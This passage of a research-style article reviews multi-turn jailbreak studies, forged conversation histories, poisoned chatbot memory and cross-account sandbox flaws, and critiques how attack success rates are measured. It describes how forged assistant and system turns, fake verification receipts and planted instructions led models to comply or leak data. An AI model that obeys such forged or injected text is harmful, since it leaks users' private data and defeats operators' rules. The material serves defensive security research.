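| Strategy refinement | a plan for the attack, which may change after each reply | feedback | usually the whole chat |
| Trajectory branching | several related chats, in which the attacker pursues the promising ones | repeated tries and feedback | the related chats together |
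| Session splitting | parts of the goal in separate chats | none of the three | all the chats together |

Unlike the other attacks, session splitting doesn't have to weaken any refusal. The attacker divides a request across separate chats, and the model answers each part as it would for anyone else. The attacker then combines the answers elsewhere. Adding turns to any one of those chats would not help the attacker.

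Li, Wulianghai and colleagues also tested whether escalation works because of its order or because it makes the conversation longer. Before making the harmful request, they asked seven open models, all several generations old, a series of questions. The questions grew steadily more harmful, stayed mild or came in a jumbled order, always over the same number of turns. On average across the models, the final request succeeded 89% of the time after the rising sequence, 77% after the mild one and 60% after the jumbled one.

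Order therefore mattered on average, but not for every model. The mild and rising sequences both succeeded 96% of the time on Vicuna-7b, and the jumbled and rising sequences both succeeded 100% of the time on Mistral. The effect was clearest on Llama-3, where the rising sequence succeeded 82% of the time and the others less than half the time.

In a second experiment, an escalating attack called FITD, for "foot in the door", succeeded on 71% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 18% for simple persistence over a similar number of turns. The size of that gap is somewhat uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues found that FITD's own judge was lenient. It counted 87% of attacks on GPT-4o as successes, but only 18% counted when three judges had to agree.

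### Fifty replies under pressure

Most of these tests end after five or ten turns. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested what happens when a user keeps going. They gave three open-weight models (OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B) two harmful requests. One asked for medical advice that should come from a professional, such as medication doses, and the other asked for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user and kept pursuing the original request. Llama Guard 4 labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, and Salmani and Lewis measured the share labelled safe at each point in the conversation.

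Salmani and Lewis count depth in messages, starting from 0 for the opening request, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. In the short conversations, each side wrote two alternatives at every step, and they followed all 2,048 paths, repeating this with ten random seeds. The number of paths doubles with every message, so for the long conversations they sampled 2,500 paths for each model and request.

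| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Repeated tries alone cannot explain these numbers. If every reply had the same chance of being unsafe, the share of safe replies would be the same at every depth, even as the chance of at least one unsafe reply rose. So either the simulated user got better at asking or the history changed how the model answered.

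Salmani and Lewis tried to separate the effect of the conversation history from that of the user's new messages by having Llama Guard rate the simulated user's messages as well as the model's replies. In the run they plot, the user's messages generally became safer while the replies became less safe, which suggests that the history was responsible. But a user can still pursue a harmful goal with a mild follow-up question that refers to an earlier answer, and Salmani and Lewis say that their experiments do not isolate a cause.

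The result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that simple persistence hardly helps, but the two experiments tested different kinds of persistence. The attacker in the earlier experiment made only minor changes to one request and stopped after a fixed number of attempts. The simulated user here could write new follow-ups for fifty turns, using the model's replies as feedback. The measures also differ, because a reply can be labelled unsafe without giving the user what they wanted. For example, a reply about medication could be unsafe without answering the original question.

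Salmani and Lewis call their results a proof of concept. The study covers two requests, one judge and three fairly small models with no guardrails around them, so its percentages are not estimates for commercial assistants. Still, the first-reply scores are a poor guide to the later ones. On the weapons request, all three models' first replies were safe 100% of the time, but by the fifty-first reply their safe rates ranged from 36% to 44%.

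### Why refusals weaken

One explanation is that safety training concentrates on short exchanges. Zhou and colleagues argued in 2024 that the examples used for safety fine-tuning typically contained a single user message and a single reply. A model trained this way gets much more practice at refusing an opening message than at refusing the tenth, after nine friendly answers.

The best evidence that refusals weaken over a conversation comes from circuit breakers, a defence that worked on single prompts. This training method disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), automated scorers counted 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks on a model with this protection as successful. The scorers were sometimes wrong, so the researchers also carried out five attacks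 by hand to confirm that the protection could fail.

Crescendo succeeds less often on GPT-5, which also fits this explanation, since better training on long conversations would have that effect. But OpenAI also runs safety classifiers on GPT-5, and the attack rates don't show how much of the improvement came from training and how much from the classifiers.

Another explanation is that early instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. The system prompt stays in the context but makes up a smaller share of it, and models can use information in long contexts unevenly. Salmani and Lewis mention this as a possible cause but don't test it.

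The timing of the results suggests that loss of early instructions is not the main reason refusals weaken. Safety began to fall at depth 3 or 4, and between 67% and 75% of the total drop had happened by the sixth reply, when the conversations were still short. The experiment on the order of questions also found large differences between conversations with the same number of turns. Loss of early instructions may matter more for rules found only in the system prompt, such as the shop's refund limit, than for refusals the model learned in training.

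The remaining explanation is pressure to stay consistent. Once a model has accepted a framing or given part of an answer, refusing the next step would contradict its earlier replies. The experiments on precedent and many-shot jailbreaking support this most directly, because they vary the earlier replies and measure the effect. It would also explain why the model's replies did not recover even when the simulated user's messages became milder.

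Consistency should help a model that begins by refusing, as the models in the long study nearly always did, but only until the model slips. A model that picks its words partly at random will sometimes slip if a user keeps trying, and consistency then helps the attacker.

Suppose that 15% of safe replies are followed by an unsafe one, and 8% of unsafe replies are followed by a safe one. Among conversations that begin with a safe reply, about 52% would have a safe sixth reply and 35% a safe fifty-first. The measured values for Gemma on the weapons request were 52% and 36%.

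The close fit proves nothing, because there were two adjustable numbers and only two values to match. The calculation does show that a steep fall followed by a slow one can occur even if the length of the conversation has no effect of its own, since both chances stay fixed throughout. Under these assumptions, though, the decline would be nearly over by the fifteenth reply. The run that Salmani and Lewis plot shows a further fall near the end, so slips and consistency probably do not fully explain the decline.

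### A long harmless conversation with one forbidden request

These explanations are easier to tell apart when no attack precedes the request. Suppose a customer spends forty turns asking a shop's assistant about kettles and recipes, then asks once for something the model should refuse. The customer hasn't retried, learned from earlier refusals or escalated. The history also contains no forbidden answers, so consistency should weaken the refusal only slightly, through the model's general habit of saying yes. If safety training covered mainly short exchanges, or if early instructions fade, the refusal should get weaker as the chat gets longer.

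A very short conversation history appears to weaken refusals only slightly. *ALTSTEER* (2026) placed one harmless question and answer on a related topic before each harmful request and measured an internal signal associated with refusal. The signal was active for 93.0% of the requests on their own and 89.5% after the harmless exchange. The change in actual refusals could be larger or smaller than the change in this internal signal.

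Longer contexts seem to matter more. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) places a harmful goal inside a long harmless text and finds that the goal's position can decide whether the attack works. To reduce the risk, it recommends placing the user's request at the end of the context, where chat applications already put the newest message.

The same work reports initial experiments with o3, a 2025 OpenAI model. The model refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the same request was part of a long, multi-turn task. This setup is closer to the customer's case, although a long task can differ from a long chat in ways other than length.

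If that result holds for ordinary chats, which contain no earlier forbidden answers, then consistency with such answers cannot be the only reason that refusals weaken. The result would not show whether the cause is training on short exchanges or the fading of early instructions. An operator could test this by repeating the system prompt just before the forbidden request. If refusals returned to their usual rate, the early instructions had probably faded. If refusals stayed weak, the more likely cause would be that training on short exchanges had not taught the model to refuse this late in a conversation.

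## Single-turn and multi-turn attack rates compared

Many widely used safety tests for language models are single-turn, meaning the tester sends one hostile prompt and judges the reply. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) cite as examples HarmBench, a set of 510 harmful requests, and AILuminate, an industry benchmark with over 43,000 prompts. They argue that such tests understate the risk from an attacker who keeps talking.

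With the same goal, model and safeguards, the best multi-turn attacker must do at least as well as the best single-turn attacker, because a multi-turn attacker can open with the same prompt and continue if it fails. The size of the advantage is harder to determine, because most published comparisons change several things besides the number of turns.

### Cisco's fifteen models

Conley and Chang, of the networking and security company Cisco, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. All were closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's interface. The researchers sent each model 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in total. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt from one message to the next. Strategies included adopting a persona, reframing a refused request, splitting a task into parts and Crescendo's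 gradual escalation.

Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
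| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

The other six, four Claude models and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12% and 17%.

The two tests rank the models very differently. Nova 2 Lite had one of the highest single-turn rates but the lowest multi-turn rate. GPT-5.4's single-turn rate was only slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.5's, but its multi-turn rate was more than twice Claude's. Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, which applies to eight of the 15 models.

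Attack success depended much more on the model than on the strategy. Across all the models, the weakest strategy (Crescendo) succeeded 20% of the time and the strongest (adopting a persona) 30%. Within each strategy, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points.

The two Grok rows are the cleanest comparison in the study because they differ in only one setting of the same model. Turning reasoning on lowered the multi-turn attack rate by 45 points and the single-turn rate by 10. An operator who turns reasoning off to get faster replies could make the system much less secure, and users would see no notice of this in the product.

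Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. In its summary of the study, it concludes that security has to move outside the model and names its own product, Cisco AI Defense, as one the findings are meant to inform. Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would add, so the percentages don't describe any particular chatbot. They call the design "comparative rather than causal".

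### What the gap can and cannot mean

The study is better suited to comparing models than to comparing single-turn and multi-turn attack rates. Every model faced the same single-turn prompts, so a difference in their single-turn rates is evidence of a difference between the models. The multi-turn attacks came from a different collection. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice were the most successful topics in the single-turn test, while murder was the most successful in the multi-turn test, at 61% of 75 attacks. If the multi-turn goals were easier or harder overall, the two rates would differ even if conversation had no effect.

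The attacker in a conversation may also get more chances. Conley and Chang give no turn limit or rule for retries, so the size of this advantage is unknown, but we can work out how large it would have to be. If p is the single-turn rate and q the multi-turn rate, the number of independent single tries that would produce q is

n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

Solving the repeated-tries formula for n gives about 10 tries for GPT-5.4, 7 for Gemini 3 Pro and 5 for Claude Opus 4.5. These are ordinary lengths for a multi-turn attack, so extra tries alone could in principle produce the whole rise for these models, even if the conversation did not weaken their refusals at all.

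The calculation doesn't show that repetition explains the multi-turn rate, because real tries are unlikely to be independent, and repetition helps less when some prompts work far better than others. In the single-turn test, prompts using a technique that Cisco labels "Imposter AI" worked 37.5% of the time across the 15 models, while some rarely used techniques almost never worked. Matching the multi-turn rate by repetition would therefore take more tries than the formula gives, and might be impossible. But an attacker who changes approach after each refusal could gain more than the formula predicts.

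Success rates against all three Nova models fell by at least 26 points from single-turn to multi-turn attacks, even though extra chances can only raise a success rate. Something else must differ between the tests, such as the goals, the quality of the attacks or the judging. The single prompts may have contained jailbreak techniques to which the Nova models are unusually vulnerable, and the multi-turn attackers may have used them less. If so, Nova 2 Lite is no safer in a chat than its single-turn rate of 34% suggests, because the same prompts would work there too. Operators reading such results should plan for the higher of the two rates.

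Attack rates also depend on whether a study counts attacks or conversations. Conley and Chang report the share of attacks that succeeded, and conversations contained 4.8 attacks on average. Claude Opus 4.5's 11% could mean that about 11% of conversations contained a successful attack, if the successes were concentrated in a few conversations, or that 54% did, if no conversation had more than one.

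This also affects the margins of error, which the study calculates as if every attack were independent. Each model was tested with roughly 466 attacks from 97 conversations. For GPT-5.4, the 95% margin is about 4 points if the attacks are independent and about 9 if all the attacks in a conversation succeed or fail together. Even with the wider margin, GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate is far above 2.74%, but the differences among the Claude models, which are at most 5 points, could be due to chance.

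### Same goals, different attackers

Single-turn and multi-turn attack rates are easier to compare when both tests use the same harmful goals. *MultiBreak*, a benchmark of 10,389 scripted attacks with two to six turns each, compares its scripts with single prompts that another attack generator, ADV-LLM, wrote for the same goals. The multi-turn scripts succeeded more often, and the difference grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single prompts succeeded least often, six-turn scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

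The comparison favors the multi-turn scripts, though, because the benchmark kept only those that had already worked often enough against a group of test models. It reports no such selection for the single prompts. The 44.8-point gain also comes from the five categories with the lowest single-turn rates. Low rates can reflect bad luck as well as real difficulty, so new single prompts would probably succeed more often in some of those categories. Because the scripts were fixed in advance, none of the gain came from an attacker reacting to the replies during the test.

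*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested existing single-turn and multi-turn attacks on three open models, using the same three sets of harmful requests and the same judge. An attack counts as single-turn if the successful prompt works by itself, even if finding it takes many calls, as it can with PAIR's rewriting loop. The best single-turn method, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 41% of requests on average. Four multi-turn methods that follow a planned procedure, including Crescendo and X-Teaming, averaged 22% to 38%.

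The results behind those averages differ greatly between targets. On Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on about 71% of requests and beat all four multi-turn methods. On gpt-oss-20b, it succeeded on only about 4%, and the other two single-turn methods did no better. X-Teaming and another multi-turn method, ActorAttack, each reached about 35% on that model, while Crescendo reached 8%. A low single-turn rate is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist multi-turn attacks.

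He and colleagues also trained their own attacker, TRACE, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. TRACE averaged an 85% success rate with at most five turns per attempt. It did better than multi-turn methods that made as many calls to the target on average, or far more, so its advantage can't come from extra chances during the test. However, the count of test calls leaves out TRACE's extensive practice beforehand against the same models it later attacked.

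The same experiment shows how much the attacker's skill matters. Before training, the small model behind TRACE succeeded on 29% of requests with the same turn limit. Training raised its success rate by 56 points, slightly more than the largest gap between the columns in Cisco's table. Comparing a skilled multi-turn attacker with a mediocre single-turn one can produce a wide gap that has little to do with the number of turns.

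He and colleagues tested which turns an attack needs by removing one earlier exchange at a time from finished attacks and having the target answer the final message again. In successful attacks, removing an exchange made the attack fail 47.1% of the time and made no difference the other 52.9%. Some of those failures may be due to chance, because a model answering a second time can refuse even with its full history. Rerunning the final message with nothing removed would show how often that happens. In failed attacks, removing an exchange made the attack succeed 5.9% of the time, so earlier turns occasionally work against the attack.

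### How much searching the attacker may do

Zhang and colleagues tested only multi-turn attacks, so their benchmark cannot show that these succeed more often than single-turn attacks, although Uchibeke cites it as evidence that they do. It does show how much a multi-turn attack's success rate can vary when the attack and the model stay the same.

The table gives each attack's results for GPT-5 on 159 harmful requests. "Original rules" means the attack used its own judge and search limits. "Tight budget" means the ten-exchange limit, with three retries per turn and no restarts. "Three judges" counts a success only if all three agree.

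| Attack on GPT-5 | Original rules | Tight budget | Three judges | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81% | 46% | 21% | 11% |
| FITD | 71% | 65% | 12% | 8% |
| X-Teaming | 57% | 32% | 38% | 25% |
| ActorBreaker | 35% | 15% | 26% | 11% |
| Crescendo | 24% | 25% | 19% | 18% |

Crescendo moves from last place to second, and FITD from second to last. Chain of Attack, which can keep backtracking until a conversation succeeds, loses 70 points. The difference between its original 81% and a single-turn rate would mostly reflect a lenient judge and the attacker's repeated attempts.

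Zhang and colleagues kept the budget and the judges fixed and swapped parts between attacks to see what made Crescendo work. Replacing the part that writes the messages usually lowered the success rate the most. Changing how the attack rewords a refused message, or how it decides whether to retry, restart or stop, had less effect. The two strongest message-writing parts, Crescendo's and X-Teaming's, use the previous replies to write each message, which may be why they do well.

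One experiment tested whether an attacker needs many different strategies. X-Teaming's message writer got a new strategy for every run, while Crescendo's kept one strategy and relied on random variation in its wording. After enough runs, the two reached similar success rates. Much of the success that seems to come from inventive strategy can therefore come from repeating one good attack, because the conversation can go differently each time. Single-turn attackers can rerun prompts too, and a comparison that gives them only one try doesn't account for this.

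### The same messages with and without their history

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks using the same recorded messages. The messages come from a public hacking contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to persuade a simulated bank's payment agent to send money where its rules did not allow. Uchibeke replayed their 4,371 attacks against 14 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. One replay sent only the attacker's final message, and the other sent all of the attacker's messages in order. An attack succeeded if the agent made a forbidden payment, which software could check without a judge.

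The table covers the three difficulty levels that allowed payments to some recipients but not others and had no additional check between the model and the payment tool.

| Type of attack | Final message only | All messages |
|---|---|---|
| Text imitating structured data, including forged receipts | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
| Claims of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| Direct requests for a transfer | 1 of 13,188 | 3 of 12,730 |
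| Six other types together | 3 of 5,067 | 2 of 4,939 |

Overall, the success rate rose about fourteenfold, from 0.03% to 0.35%. Without the top row, it only doubled, from 0.02% to 0.05%, and the counts are so small that a few lucky attacks could explain the increase. Almost all of the overall rise came from 103 attempts in eight sessions, in which the attacker forged a message to look as if the bank's verification tool had already approved the recipient. These attempts worked on seven of the 14 models.

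Even this comparison is somewhat biased against single-message attacks. Among the attempts with forged receipts, the final-message replay has 532 results, or 38 attempts run on each of 14 models. In the other 65, the forgery was probably in an earlier message, so the replay would have removed the attack itself. The contestants also didn't write their final messages to stand alone. An attacker limited to one message would put the forgery and the request together, and the experiment doesn't show how often that would work. The full replay also gives the agent several messages to respond to, and therefore several chances to pay.

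The experiment does show that an average over many attacks can hide which of them produce the effect. A single session accounts for 67 of the 140 forbidden payments in the table, because Uchibeke replayed each of its attempts on every model. He therefore calculates his margins of error by session. He discloses that he founded the company that makes the payment check tested elsewhere in the study. This conflict of interest has less bearing on this table, which involves no such check, and he has released the data so that others can recount the payments.

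### What a fair test has to report

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on how researchers evaluate models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) conclude that jailbreak success depends on what the attacker may do, how many attempts they get, who judges the result and which defences are active. They ask researchers to fix the number of attempts before the test begins. In their survey, they did not count a high success rate as stronger evidence when the number of attempts or the judge was unclear.

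For a comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks, at least five rules need to be public.

| Rule | What to state | How it can change the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | the most messages allowed in one conversation | every extra reply is another chance for the attacker |
| Retries | how often the attacker may resend or reword a refused message, and whether the refusal stays in the history | a visible refusal can make the next one more likely |
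| Resets | how many new conversations the attacker may start for each goal | a reset discards a failed conversation and tries again |
| Judge | who or what decides, by which criteria, and on which replies | lenient judges count partial answers as successes |
| Stopping rule | whether the attack ends at the first success or after a fixed number of turns | stopping at the first success keeps a lucky reply |

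With these rules in place, researchers can give both attackers the same number of calls to the model. Let S₀(B) be the share of goals that an attacker reaches within B calls when every call starts a new conversation. Let S₁(B) be the share when the attacker may also continue an existing one. Both attackers read every reply, pursue the same goals and have had the same training or tuning effort. The gain from conversation history is then

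S₁(B) − S₀(B)

Both conditions allow repeated tries and feedback, so the difference between their rates shows the effect of the accumulated context. Suppose that GPT-5.4 gave in on 20% of goals when an attacker had ten separate calls, and on 25% when the attacker could continue the conversation. The accumulated context would then explain 5 points, and most of the 22-point gap in Cisco's table would come from extra tries and feedback. None of the studies above reports these two rates for GPT-5.4. Reporting the rates for several values of B would also help, because an operator who blocks an account after three refusals needs a different number from one who never blocks accounts.

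The judge needs a separate check because automated judges can disagree widely, and a judge that is accurate for one model can be badly wrong for another. When *MultiBreak*'s scripts ran once against a small DeepSeek model, Llama Guard counted 83% as successes and GPT-4o-mini counted 27%. Human reviewers of a sample agreed with Llama Guard's verdicts on that model 77% of the time, but Llama Guard flagged 60% of the replies that the reviewers considered harmless. On GPT-4.1-mini, it flagged none of the harmless replies in the sample.

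These errors do more damage in a multi-turn test that stops at the first apparent success. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and a model never gives a harmful one. In a single-turn test, the model's measured success rate would be 2%. In a ten-turn test that checks every reply, it would be

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

if the errors are independent. The model would seem nine times as vulnerable in conversation without having failed once. To catch this, researchers can run the same judge over equally long conversations that contain no attack and report how many it flags.

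## Forged histories and poisoned memory

An attacker who can write the conversation history can invent ten turns instead of leading the model through them, because the model can't check whether the exchange it receives ever took place. The record can go wrong in four ways.

A user can type text that looks like earlier turns into an ordinary message. A client (the user's browser or app) can alter the real history before sending it. Hostile content can get into persistent memory, the notes a system stores and puts into later conversations. A fault can let one person access another person's session. Users who forge their own history mostly harm the operator, while a poisoned memory or an exposed session usually harms another user.

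### Text that looks like earlier turns

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of a forged history. It assumes an attacker who can only type into the chat box, cannot edit earlier messages, and knows nothing about the target model or its message format. Even an attacker who knew the format might not be able to copy it. OpenAI's interface, for example, rejected messages that contained its special tokens.

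The method therefore searches for substitute templates, which have a tag for each speaker and separators that mark where messages and turns begin and end. A language model proposes templates and keeps rewriting them to find ones that work better.

To score a template, the researchers start a real dialogue with the target model and put a second, invented dialogue inside the next user message. They then ask the model to repeat its last reply exactly. The score compares the answer, a, with a reply, m:

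S(a, m) = |tokens in both a and m| / |tokens in m|

The forgery succeeds if the answer contains more than half of the invented reply's tokens and fewer than half of the real reply's. The second condition excludes answers that repeat both replies.

Models can mistake inserted text for earlier turns of a conversation even when its template differs from their own format. They therefore work out who said what partly from the meaning of the text, not only from special tokens. An attacker can use this to insert a forged reply in which the assistant has already agreed to a request, or a few forged exchanges in which it answered similar ones. Using such forged turns, Wei and colleagues got forbidden answers up to 98% of the time from GPT-3.5, 97% from Llama-2 and 86% from Llama-3.

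Those models are long out of date, but the role-confusion tests on gpt-oss-20b and the forged receipts in APort Vault show that the weakness persists.

Filtering out special tokens doesn't stop a forged transcript, because the forgery works without them. The weakness doesn't depend on dialogue either, since the transcript fits into a single e-mail.

### Histories altered by the client

A visitor who can edit the conversation history doesn't have to imitate the format, because the application adds the genuine role markers to whatever it receives. Developers can normally edit the history, and this becomes a vulnerability only when a website lets its visitors do so too.

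Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, looked for this fault in 17 chatbot plugins. These plugins let website owners add a chatbot with little programming. A web archive from August 2024 showed them on 10,417 websites, including those of local governments, universities and airports. By April 2025, the number had grown to 17,474.

Some plugins store the conversation between messages on a server, and others leave it with the company that provides the model. Eight of the 17, on about 8,000 of the sites, keep it in the visitor's browser, which sends some or all of it back with each new message. None of the eight checked that the returned history was genuine, so a visitor could rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies. In seven of them, a visitor could also add a system message, which the model treats as further instructions from the operator.

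The 8,000 sites all had an affected plugin in their code, but not all of them had a working chatbot. The two most common affected plugins were on about 6,400 of the sites. Automated checks found working chatbots on 76% of the sites with one plugin and 53% of the sites with the other, or about 4,300 in total.

Kaya and colleagues tried the attack on 300 live sites that used the most common plugin. Asking for the system prompt worked on 1% of them. A forged system message raised this to 56%, and a forged assistant message to 55%. The researchers didn't have the sites' actual system prompts to compare with, so they judged by hand whether each answer looked like one. The forged message also contained extra instructions that the simple question lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the forgery.

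Their controlled tests kept the attacker's instructions the same and changed who appeared to have written them. They simulated a sales assistant for a water-bottle company on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ran every set-up ten times. The instructions came in a forged system message, a forged assistant message or an ordinary user message. Over all the tasks, the user message was the least effective.

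One task was to make the model reveal its system prompt. Forged system messages succeeded in about 60% of runs and forged assistant messages in about 30%. Stricter system prompts made little difference.

Another task was to make the sales assistant write computer code, which stands in for any unrelated work that the site owner would pay for. This worked in 25% to 100% of cases when role boundaries failed, compared with 0% to 25% when they held. The system prompt did help on this task. Telling the model to stick to its role cut successes by almost half, and specifically forbidding it to write code roughly halved them again.

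In the most harmful task, the attacker tried to make the model use a staff notification tool to post a link of the attacker's choice to a channel that the whole company could read. Stricter system prompts did not prevent the attack, and in some cases it succeeded more often with them. On Google's models, an ordinary user message was enough every time, so protecting the conversation history would not have helped.

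The tests are better evidence about the set-ups than about the risk at any particular website, because Kaya and colleagues chose the most effective of five wordings for each goal and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Only OpenAI's models received forged system messages in these tests. Anthropic's and Google's models accepted a single system message at the top, and extra ones usually caused an error. This limit also protected websites whose plugins didn't check messages. But some current Claude models accept system instructions mid-conversation, so a plugin that forwards whatever the browser sends could give visitors the operator's authority on those models too.

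Site owners would have had trouble noticing an attack, because none of the affected plugins showed the forged messages in its dashboard. Replaying the saved conversation after an incident would not have reproduced the context the model received. The developer of the most common plugin, which accounted for about half of the affected sites, fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. The second most common plugin remained vulnerable but now logs a warning.

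An altered request can also harm someone who reads the chat later, even when the model plays no part in the attack. NVD's *CVE-2025-66450 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes such a case in LibreChat, an application modelled on ChatGPT. In versions up to 0.8.0, an attacker could change an icon's address in a request, and LibreChat stored the changed address in the chat. People who opened a shared copy of the chat could then load a tracker from that address.

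### Notes that act in a later conversation

A forged history normally affects one conversation, while a note in persistent memory stays until somebody deletes it. Memory poisoning starts when hostile text enters a conversation. The system then has to store a note based on that text, recall the note in a later conversation and act on it:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(recalled | stored) × P(followed | recalled)

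*HackedGPT Novel AI Vulnerabilities Open the Door for Private Data Leakage*, by the security company Tenable, explains how these steps work in ChatGPT, which the company tested. Memory is on by default, and ChatGPT stores a note when the user asks it to or when the model rates something as important. An attacker's text therefore only has to influence that rating. ChatGPT then includes its memories in the context of later conversations, so the probability of recall is close to 1. The probability would be lower in a system that retrieves only the notes relevant to each question, and an attacker would have to write a note that matches what the victim is likely to ask.

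Tenable used this design for an attack called persistent memory injection, one of seven weaknesses it disclosed in November 2025. According to Express Computer's *Seven Critical Vulnerabilities Open ChatGPT to Data Theft and Hijacking*, the harmful instructions stayed active after the user closed the app and could expose private information in later sessions until someone removed them. Tenable tested ChatGPT-4o and found several of the weaknesses still present in ChatGPT-5. OpenAI had fixed only some of them by publication.

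The hostile text can come from a web page that the assistant reads or, more directly, from a link that the user clicks. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes links to ChatGPT that contained a message, which the site submitted without asking for confirmation when the user clicked. In Tenable's example, the message is a request for a lasting change in how ChatGPT replies. The system would treat the request as the user's own, although the user never wrote it.

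In the MINJA memory attack, about 78% of the planted records led to the attacker's goal, if the attack's two average success rates cover the same attempts. On that assumption, most of the failures happened after storage, when the agent didn't recall the record or didn't follow it.

A stored note also gets many chances to work. If a note has a 5% chance of misleading the model in any one conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 30 conversations is

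1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

All of these tries happen when the victim uses the assistant normally, so limiting the attacker's retries or blocking the attacker's account doesn't help. In practice, the chance of success also depends on what the victim asks about. For example, the false note about refunds in Ann's file has no effect until she asks for a refund.

A note can also remain in memory after the attacker loses access to the account. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* describes this problem for custom instructions, the preferences that a ChatGPT user sets for their chats. An attacker who alters them can keep influencing the replies after the victim's session token, which keeps the user logged in, has expired. The owner of a hijacked account therefore has to check it for changes the attacker made, as well as log everyone out.

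### One session reachable from another

On 8 September 2026, Alexey Bukhteyev of the security company Check Point published "The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox", a report on a flaw in ChatGPT that let one account send commands to another and receive the results.

ChatGPT runs each user's code in a container, an isolated environment that cannot directly contact other users' containers. Containers sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them all reach one internal service that supplied it. That service also let containers attach short pieces of text to its stored files. Check Point Research, quoted in TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, found that text written from one account was "fully readable from a different account's container moments later". A sender could split longer data into several pieces.

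IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that the victim's session first had to take in an instruction that the attacker had prepared. Without one, nothing would lead a container to put private information in this channel. The instruction could come from a shared conversation, a prompt that the victim copied or a customised version of ChatGPT. The model then looked for commands in the shared service while it answered the victim's questions, carried them out and left the results there for the attacker.

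In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT fetched data from the victim's connected Gmail account and sent it to the attacker within a single turn, while the victim saw only a normal answer. OpenAI has since closed this channel by shutting down the service involved.

The flaw was partly a language model problem and partly a conventional access control mistake. The containers needed to read from the service to install software, but their credentials also let them write to it. The attack also depended on the model following the planted instruction. Removing the write permission would have closed the channel, though the attacker could still have tried to get the data out another way. If the model had ignored the instruction, the channel would have stayed open but carried no private data.

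This flaw was serious mainly because the attacker could reach whatever the victim's session could access; the exposure of stored chats was a lesser concern. The session's access included the current conversation and expanded with each connected app.

On 28 October 2026, the security company Parameter disclosed an ordinary web flaw in ChatGPT that stored chats made much more serious. According to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026), a user who opened a malicious shared link could expose their entire chat history, including chats they had never shared.

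The shared ChatGPT conversation contained a preview of a web page and an interactive graph. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT* explains that the preview ran in isolation, but that the software displaying the graph accepted messages from any sender. Code from the preview could therefore get into the main page and run there with the victim's login.

The attack worked without a model having to follow an instruction. The same flaw on a website that stored nothing about its users would have exposed far less. Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October, and ChatGPT's web version has blocked the attack since 26 October. Parameter tested the attack only on its own accounts and found no evidence that anyone had used it against real users.

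Similar flaws have appeared since ChatGPT's early months. One involved a web cache, which keeps copies of pages to load them faster. In March 2023, Security Affairs reported that the researcher Ayoub Fathi had found a way to make the cache save a victim's private data at an address an attacker could open. SecurityWeek adds that his method bypassed OpenAI's fix for an earlier flaw and could expose full chats as well as their titles.

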